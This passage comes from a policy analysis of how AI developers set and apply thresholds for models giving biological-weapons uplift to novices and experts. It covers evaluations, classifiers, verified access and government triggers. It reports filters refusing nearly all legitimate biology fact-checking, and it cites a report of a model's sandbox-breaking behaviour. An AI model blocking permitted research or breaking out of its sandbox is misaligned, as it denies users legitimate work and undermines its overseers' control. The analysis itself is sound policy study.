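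Zhang was at Scale AI when he co-wrote the computer-based study of novice uplift. The Hindustan Times reports that he has been a research programme manager at OpenAI since June 2026. He could bring practical knowledge that papers seldom include, such as how to recruit suitable beginners or stop them from finding the answers online. OpenAI could use this knowledge to design studies that match its threshold more closely than a benchmark does.

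It is less clear whether he would make OpenAI more or less ready to conclude that a model helps novices. His study found a large effect, which might make colleagues readier to conclude this, but he also knows the study's weaknesses. His job title does not show whether he works on biology, and OpenAI's threshold was the same in September as when he arrived.

### One small community

The companies may have ended up with similar concerns because they hired from the same small community. Karnofsky's career best illustrates this. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which the Berkman Klein Center describes as one of the largest philanthropic funders of both AI risk reduction and biosecurity since 2015. While he helped run it, he sat on OpenAI's board when Anthropic's future founders worked there. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he had close ties to the company long before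 it hired him. Ideas could have passed between these organisations for years without anyone changing jobs.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, supports SecureBio, whose tests several developers share. Mathews and Goldman link the funder to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with dangers that could end humanity. Young researchers who entered AI safety through this movement would have met engineered pandemics as a standard example of such a danger. If several companies hired such researchers, each company could have come to worry about untrained attackers without copying the others. Common funding can affect which questions people have the time and money to study, though it does not require them to agree.

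These ties explain the choice of biology better than they explain the wording of the threshold. Anthropic had the closest documented ties to the community, through Christiano and ARC Evals, but its first policy omitted the novice criterion. People from the same community also chose different baseline years.

The community explanation is also hard to disprove, because it is compatible with companies adopting the criterion at the same time or years apart, with or without any hires. The hiring explanation is more specific about timing, and only Leike's move is consistent with it. Records of who attended the same workshops or advised the same companies before each threshold appeared would be better evidence for a shared community, but the Forum has published none for its biology meetings.

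A small pool of experts also creates conflicts of interest when people move between a company and the organisations that assess it. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI brings in four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Such periods usually require people to wait before moving from one side to the other. SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models for biological dangers, is not among the four.

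## How developers have applied the threshold since May 2025

On 22 May 2025, ten days after the Forum published its brief, Forum member Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was well below the novice threshold. OpenAI made a similar decision in July, and Google DeepMind reported a warning of the same kind in August. None of the three said that its model had definitely crossed the threshold.

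### Claude Opus 4

Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to any model that reached the novice threshold or that it could not show to be well below it. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them when it applied them. It called the step proactive and said it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. In practice, a precautionary activation differed little from a required one, because the policy required the safeguards whenever Anthropic could not rule out the danger.

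In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic said its reason was that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests. The results were more mixed in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests.

| Test | Level that would cause concern | Opus 4's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written trial on acquiring a biological weapon | Five times the score of people with only the internet | 2.53 times |
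| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1 percent, the virologists' average | Above the level, as Sonnet 3.7 had been |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 (Sonnet 3.7: 18) |
| Designing DNA that avoids screening by suppliers | A workable design that evades several screening methods | None |
| Four sets of general laboratory questions | At or above human level on all four | Three of four |

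Opus 4 reached the stated level on only one of these tests, which Sonnet 3.7 had also reached without triggering ASL-3. The new models differed more on two long virology tasks that combined designing molecular sequences with designing laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one and 0.72 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, scored 0.55 and 0.64. Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4 results increased its concern and that Sonnet 4 remained below the level that would show a dangerous ability. It released Sonnet 4 under the older safeguards.

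Anthropic and OpenAI used the same virology questions and expert data but made different judgements about which experts a model had to beat. Anthropic set its level of concern at the virologists' average, while OpenAI used 31 percent. A model that scored 25 percent would therefore exceed Anthropic's level but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block only a small class of CBRN material. Anthropic concentrated on preventing "universal" jailbreaks, which would let an attacker extract long chains of instructions, and did not try to block every individual fact. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit would make stealing them slow.

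### The fivefold cut-off

Anthropic's most direct evidence on novice uplift was its written trial. People with only the internet scored 25 percent, and the score with Opus 4 was about 63 percent, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic considered this increase low enough to keep the risk acceptable but too high to rule out the need for ASL-3. Critics have questioned how Anthropic set the cut-off.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had not explained where the factor of five came from. Five times 25 percent is 125 percent, so if scores could not exceed 100 percent, even a perfect model could have reached only a factor of four, and the warning could never have gone off. The cut-off would make sense if scores could exceed 100 percent, but the system card did not include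 the range of scores or the marking scheme.

Whether a result reaches the cut-off of five also depends on the measure used. If the two scores were success rates, the odds of success would have risen by a factor of about 5.2, just above the cut-off. Rubric scores are not success rates, so this calculation does not show that Anthropic should have reported a crossing.

Ho and Berg nevertheless thought that Anthropic was largely justified. They found that the tests did not provide strong evidence that a model could enable amateurs to make a weapon, mainly because written tests measure too little of the process, which also made the danger hard to rule out. The wet-lab trial published in February 2026, which included Opus 4, was similarly inconclusive about physical work.

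### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run software for the user. It treated the product as high capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so under its revised framework. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations automatically and acted against accounts that broke its rules. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. It used almost the same words about GPT-5 a few weeks later.

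On 1 August, Google DeepMind reported in a model card that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer on hard problems, had reached the early-warning level for the CBRN threshold. The company sets this level below the threshold to give itself time to prepare, so a model can reach it without the company considering the threshold crossed.

| Company and model | Stated finding | Rule behind the response |
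| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 | The company must show that a model is well below the threshold |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices | The company may treat a model as high as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning level reached | The warning comes before the threshold |

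Three similar decisions in just over ten weeks suggest that the companies had come to share a way of acting under uncertainty. Shared wording is a weaker explanation, because Google DeepMind issued its warning in the same summer as the others even though its threshold concerned people with few resources, not people with little training. The companies' best models also had similar abilities at the time, and all were doing well on virology questions, so almost any biology threshold could have led to similar decisions.

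Outsiders could not easily check whether the companies were applying the same standard. Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and noted that people seldom know how one company's model performs on another's private tests. Multiple-choice and similar benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's tests of Llama 4 were less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI had tested for biological risk. xAI's later rule counts refusals, so it cannot produce a finding comparable to the other three.

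### Anthropic's two levels in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and amended it four more times by July. It replaced the novice threshold and the threshold for state programmes with two levels, non-novel and novel weapons production. In its reports on individual models, Anthropic calls these levels CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
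| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities |
| What the model must do | Significantly help them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
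| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat |

CB-1 keeps the novice wording of October 2024 almost unchanged. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from it, as OpenAI had done in April 2025, so the two companies' novice thresholds now cover the same weapons. But Anthropic no longer states in the threshold whether "significantly help" means compared with a search engine, a textbook or another company's chatbot.

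The baseline for CB-2 includes the AI models of 2023, whereas the 2024 wording left open whether to include them. If a team could get a piece of expert advice from a 2023 chatbot, Anthropic would not count that advice as uplift. OpenAI, which compares its models with the tools of 2021, would count it, and so would Google DeepMind, whose baseline excludes generative AI.

Anthropic also separated what it would do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. At CB-2, it recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, but for itself it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it could not commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, an argument related to its earlier clauses about rivals.

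The policy no longer ties each level to a list of tests or safeguards. Instead, a developer at CB-1 should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. Two companies could therefore use the same threshold but accept very different cases for safety.

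### The findings on Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave to selected organisations in 2026, was a clearer case than Opus 4. *CB Threat Models*, a web page that summarises the model's system card, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1. The model could give specific, actionable information and combine knowledge from different fields, and it saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic described the risk of catastrophe remaining after safeguards as "very low but not negligible".

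This moved the company from "could not rule out" to "likely crossed", but the summary describes help to experts more directly than help to novices. A model that saves a virologist a week has knowledge that a beginner lacks. No published wet-lab trial has tested whether beginners could apply that knowledge with a model of that generation.

In June Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, covering two products built on the same model. The company judged that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, although it also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still applied extra protections against novel weapons. With Opus 4 a year earlier, it had also added safeguards before it was willing to say that the model had crossed a threshold.

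Anthropic kept to this judgement in August, when it published a Risk Report covering all its public models. According to the investor site Webull, Anthropic did not claim that its models could replace the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons. It rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

### Safeguards in daily use

A finding on a threshold matters only if the safeguards work, and their record in 2026 is uneven. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an admission in Anthropic's August Risk Report that the classifiers introduced with Opus 4 had not run on traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and because of it Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Webull reports that the company fixed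 the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere.

The contractors posed less risk than the public because Anthropic paid for their work and had access to their conversations. But the lapse began the month Anthropic announced the protections. An outsider who read only the threshold and the announcement would have believed that the promised protections were in place.

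Filters that work as intended can also block legitimate work. Turner, who published a review of biosecurity benchmarks in 2026, tried to check its facts with AI agents but got refusals from nearly every model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests. The model still refused dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

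By November Anthropic was giving users different levels of access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. The widely available one, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. Organisations that pass a life sciences verification programme can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser filters. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

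Verified access may reduce the harm that filters do to legitimate research. It protects less well against an attacker with real credentials, since a working virologist could pass a check that would stop a novice. The tradeoff is sensible if the main danger comes from novices, but less so if it comes from experts.

Safeguards differ between companies too. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer high-risk biology prompts than the best models did. A threshold based on a model's capabilities doesn't measure this difference.

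### From novices to trained scientists

Anthropic's explanations now focus on skilled attackers. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warned that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes. The novice threshold was written for people who would struggle to understand such research, let alone use it to disguise a dangerous task.

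In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) describes the blocked users as scientists whose work could support weapons development. One was studying how the H5N1 influenza virus adapts to mammals. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* adds that the users had hidden which countries they were in.

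These cases are weak evidence of how common each type of attacker is. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes the most notable activity Anthropic found, not a typical sample. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they aren't evidence of what people attempt with the strongest models. A reviewer may also find a scientist's questions about mammalian adaptation more alarming than a beginner's confused questions, even if the beginner means harm.

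Developers' thresholds for experts differ more than their thresholds for novices. Anthropic's March 2025 version covered state programmes with moderate resources, and a model could meet it by substantially accelerating their existing work. By July 2026, Anthropic's test was whether a model could replace a specialist. OpenAI's critical threshold is met if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The Forum's July 2026 brief did not propose a common wording.

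If a model let a leading virologist design a dangerous new pathogen in two years instead of about ten, Anthropic's 2025 wording would probably have covered it as an acceleration of existing work, provided she belonged to a state programme. Its 2026 wording probably does not, because the team already has its specialist and does not need the model to fill that role. OpenAI would have to decide whether the model "enables" someone who would eventually have succeeded without it. If a model instead filled the specialist's role for a well-funded group that had none, from the pathogen's design to its release, it would meet Anthropic's threshold. It would probably also meet OpenAI's if the group's recent PhDs count as experts.

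The blogger thezvi (2026) criticised this narrowing in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because looking only at substitution for scarce expertise leaves out other ways a model could help produce a novel weapon. Anthropic made the change in May 2026 to follow the threat it was worried about more closely. That reasoning has some merit, since top specialists are probably the hardest thing for a weapons programme to obtain, and a model that only speeds up routine work does not remove that obstacle. But the new definition is also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it two weeks before judging that Mythos 5 fell short of it. The timing does not show that the company changed the definition to suit the model, but having an outside body set the threshold would have avoided the suspicion.

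Some weapons, such as a modified influenza virus, do not fit clearly into either the known or the novel category. The War on the Rocks article, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools can already help moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, for example to evade drugs, but cannot invent viruses from scratch. If the article is right, the most pressing danger lies between CB-1 and CB-2, and a company could reasonably assign it to either.

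Developers' wordings of the upper threshold are diverging, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's wordings of the novice threshold have stayed similar. The novice threshold also matters less than it did, because once a company treats each new flagship model as having reached it, the threshold no longer distinguishes one release from the next. The hard decisions then concern the level above.

### Warning levels below the threshold

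One response is to keep the present thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, each tied to a safeguard agreed in advance. A warning might depend on how much time a model saves people on one step of a process, or on how often an expert has to correct its advice. Developers can collect this evidence, but they cannot ethically test whether a model would let a team design, make and release a weapon.

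The argument for warning levels is that CB-2 is easier to rule out than to confirm. Anthropic needs signs that a model could help with almost the whole process to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, but one missing step is enough to conclude that it has not. Each improvement in a model can therefore look worrying without showing that the model has crossed the threshold. If each step had its own warning level, improvement on one step would require a response.

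Anthropic made the main case against this when it abandoned preset tests in 2024, arguing that they can raise false alarms and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The record of Opus 4 supports part of this argument. Sonnet 3.7 had passed the preset level on the virology test, but this had no consequences because everyone could see that a high score on written questions did not amount to the ability to make a weapon. Ho and Berg found that most public biology benchmarks had quickly stopped distinguishing new models.

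Anthropic had no clear pass mark for one set of creative biology questions, so it treated Opus 4's score, which was similar to Sonnet 3.7's, as only weak evidence that the new model had not become much more dangerous. It acknowledged that comparing each model with the last can hide a large change made in small steps. Fixed warning levels would at least make such gradual change visible. They would help most where the developer had tied them to an action, since otherwise the company could explain the result away.

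### Triggers set by governments

A company can revise warning levels it has chosen itself. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants triggers that are agreed before an emergency and matched to particular actions. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), he recalls a night in 2023 when officials learned that H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already decided that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency. They checked hospital data, found no unusual rise in cases and did not alert the president.

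Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI.

| Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve an experimental problem that used to need expert judgement | Independent red-teaming of models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
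| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers |

He argues that AI crossed a line in 2026 and nothing followed because no one had decided beforehand what should happen. This is a fair criticism of governments but too strong a description of developers, since Anthropic tied CB-1 to safeguards and applied them.

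Panjabi's triggers are also harder to observe than the spread of influenza. Hospitals already collect data on patients, but nobody collects data on what novices achieve in laboratories with AI. Officials could not observe either of the first two triggers until the action it is meant to prompt was in place, because independent testers would be most likely to notice a novice's success, and tracing would identify an AI-generated sequence. The third trigger contains the word "substantially", which is much like the "significantly" that the Forum's members never defined. The wet-lab trial measured almost exactly what he asks about, but its result was uncertain enough that officials could have cited it for or against acting.

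SecureBio favours a standing system of independent tests and cites a recent example of what can happen without one. After Anthropic released Fable to the public, officials worried that users could get round its safeguards against cyberattacks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions but keeps the right to reimpose them. SecureBio expects a biological scare to be harder to handle this way, because it would be less clear which ability had alarmed the government. It does not say who would have the power to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

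A government could also write the wrong test into law. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues against mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour, and calls for better threat models and experiments first. A reader of SecureBio's article similarly asked how a higher score on its index of biological tests would prove that a non-expert had become more dangerous in a real laboratory. If a law had adopted the 22.1 percent average on the virology test in 2025, it would have covered Sonnet 3.7. Regulators would then have had to impose safeguards that the model's developer judged unnecessary, or rewrite the rule within months.

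Companies may also influence how high the legal threshold for government intervention is set. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed parts of Calvin's criticism of the company.

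In its own policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, with governments harmonising their standards of evidence. Companies would then no longer judge their own arguments, as they do now. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures even for reviewing its Risk Reports. It requires an external review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and redacts important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. A finding on CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself trigger a review.
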